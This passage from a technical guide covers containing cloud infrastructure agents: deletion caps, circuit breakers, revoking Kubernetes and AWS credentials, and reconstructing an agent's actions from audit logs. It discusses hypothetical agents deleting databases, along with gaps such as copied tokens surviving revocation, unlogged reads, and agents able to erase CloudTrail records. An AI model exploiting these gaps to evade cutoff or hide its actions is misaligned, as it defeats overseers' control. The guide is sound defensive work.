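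Podala Narasimha limits an agent's tool calls, model use and spending as well as its changes. His circuit breaker hands an incident to a person after repeated failed repairs. It also stops the agent if policies have repeatedly blocked its calls or if a change hasn't improved the measurement that triggered the alert. That last condition would end the restart loop described earlier after one restart, because the error rate would stay high.

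Making changes in stages limits the damage from one bad decision. Bilal and colleagues describe an agent responding to slow requests after a deployment. Its proposed repair first goes to a small part of the service, with conditions that trigger a rollback if the service gets worse. This approach suits new versions and traffic rules, but not deleting a database, because the deletion can't be tried on a small part first.

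The program that counts an agent's changes must run outside the agent and keep one total per identity, so that the agent can't reset the count by starting a new session. A gateway can do this, but an admission policy can't because it evaluates each request separately. The gateway should count affected objects rather than commands, since one `terraform destroy` or namespace deletion can remove many objects at once.

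A cap on deletions limits how much an agent can destroy before someone stops it. Suppose an agent starts deleting 40 databases, one every nine seconds. The first deletion sets off an alert, and an engineer cuts the agent off five minutes later, after it has deleted more than 30. If a gateway limited the agent to three deletions an hour, only three databases would be lost in that time.

| Controls | Deleted after 9 seconds | Deleted after 5 minutes | Deleted after 8 hours |
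|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1 | 33 | 40 |
| Alert answered in five minutes | 1 | 33 | 33 |
| Cap of three an hour | 1 | 3 | 24 |
| Both | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Without a cap, the agent would finish in six minutes, so the engineer's quick response would save only seven databases. The cap and the quick response together save 37. The cap alone offers weak protection overnight, when nobody answers the alert.

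But in every row, one database is gone within the first nine seconds. If that is the only one customers depend on, neither control helped. If the databases were deleted in random order, the important one would have a 7.5% chance of being among the first three and an 82.5% chance of being among the first 33, but neither an attacker nor an agent "fixing" a particular service picks at random. PocketOS lost its data to a single request. For a resource like that, the owner needs a control that refuses the deletion, requires approval first, or delays the point at which it becomes permanent.

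### Cutting off an agent

Stopping the agent's process does not invalidate credentials it has copied elsewhere. Podala Narasimha recommends a single, rehearsed action that revokes the agent's identity, shuts down its pods, blocks their network traffic and ends its gateway sessions. The steps required depend on the credentials.

Kubernetes has no direct way to cancel a token issued through its token request interface. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* explains that an administrator can instead delete the object to which the token is bound, such as a pod. The API server rejects the token once the object is gone, or from 60 seconds after the recorded deletion time if the deletion is still pending. Deleting the service account also works, but it cuts off everything else that uses the account. For a pod that belongs to a Deployment, the administrator should first scale the Deployment to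 zero, or Kubernetes will start a new pod with a new token.

An engineer who issues a token by hand can bind it to a Secret created for that purpose:

```
kubectl create secret generic agent-session --namespace agents
kubectl create token agent --namespace agents --duration=1h \
  --bound-object-kind=Secret --bound-object-name=agent-session
```

Deleting `agent-session` then cancels that token and no others, but only the API server is certain to reject it. Outside services that check just the token's signature accept it until it expires. AWS checks a pod's token this way before issuing cloud credentials, so someone with a stolen copy can presumably still obtain the IAM role after the pod is gone.

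AWS can't cancel temporary credentials either, but it evaluates their permissions on every request, according to AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials*. An administrator can therefore attach a policy to the role that denies everything to older sessions:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Deny",
    "Action": "*",
    "Resource": "*",
    "Condition": {
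      "DateLessThan": {"aws:TokenIssueTime": "2026-10-07T14:05:00Z"}
    }
  }]
}
```

The "Revoke active sessions" button in AWS's console adds a policy like this. The policy doesn't affect sessions that start later, so the administrator must also stop the agent from assuming the role again. AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* warns that the policy locks out everyone with a current session, which is another reason to give the agent its own role. If the agent has used one role to assume another, the second role needs its own deny policy.

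Requests signed with permanent keys carry no issue time, so the policy doesn't affect them. The administrator has to deactivate the key. Even then, an attacker may keep access through temporary tokens obtained earlier, as Netskope's *Securing AWS Temporary Tokens* explains. Similarly, changing a database password usually leaves open connections running.

| Credential | How to cut it off | What can still work afterwards |
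|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes token bound to a pod or Secret | Delete that object | Services that check only the signature, until the token expires (after an hour by default for pods) |
| Permanent Kubernetes token | Delete the Secret that holds it | Tokens the agent requested separately |
| AWS role session | Deny sessions issued before now | Newer sessions, and sessions of other roles |
| Permanent AWS key | Deactivate it | Temporary credentials made with it, for up to 36 hours |
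| Database password | Change it and close open connections | Other database accounts the agent created |

### Reconstructing what the agent reached

After cutting the agent off, the owner has to find out what it did. An agent with its own service account appears in the Kubernetes audit log under that account's name. Kubernetes can also identify the token and the pod, which distinguishes agents that share an account. In CloudTrail, the role and session name identify the agent unless the engineer uses the same ones. If the agent used the engineer's login, investigators have to compare the times of logged actions with the harness's record of commands.

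Netskope notes that CloudTrail events for actions taken with a temporary key don't show who created the key. Investigators have to match them to the separate event that recorded the key's creation.

Many reads leave no record by default. CloudTrail logs requests to list databases or fetch a value from AWS's secret store, but it doesn't log reads of individual S3 objects until someone turns on data events. It never records the queries that run inside a database. EKS cluster audit logs are off until an administrator enables them. Google Cloud disables most data-read logs by default, and Azure collects them only after someone adds a diagnostic setting. Enabling these logs later won't recover records of earlier reads, so the owner should enable them for sensitive data before an agent gets access.

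Investigators then work through the same rounds as in the calculation of total reach, but with logged events instead of permissions. If $L$ is the set of logged actions and $R$ the set the agent really performed, then

$$L \subseteq R \subseteq A_N.$$

Investigators can rule out actions that don't appear in the logs if logging was complete. If it was off, they have to assume the agent did everything it could.

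In the hypothetical laptop example, suppose the logs show that the agent started a pod as `reports` and obtained the cloud role but never assumed the deployment role. AWS logs role assumptions by default, so the owner can conclude that the agent didn't use the deployment role to reach the five services. If nobody had turned on logging for S3 reads, the owner has to treat the contents of all twelve buckets as disclosed and replace any secrets in them.

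The logs need the same protection as the backups. An agent whose role can stop CloudTrail or delete its log files can prevent or erase the record of its actions, so the organization should send logs to a separate account and lock them there.
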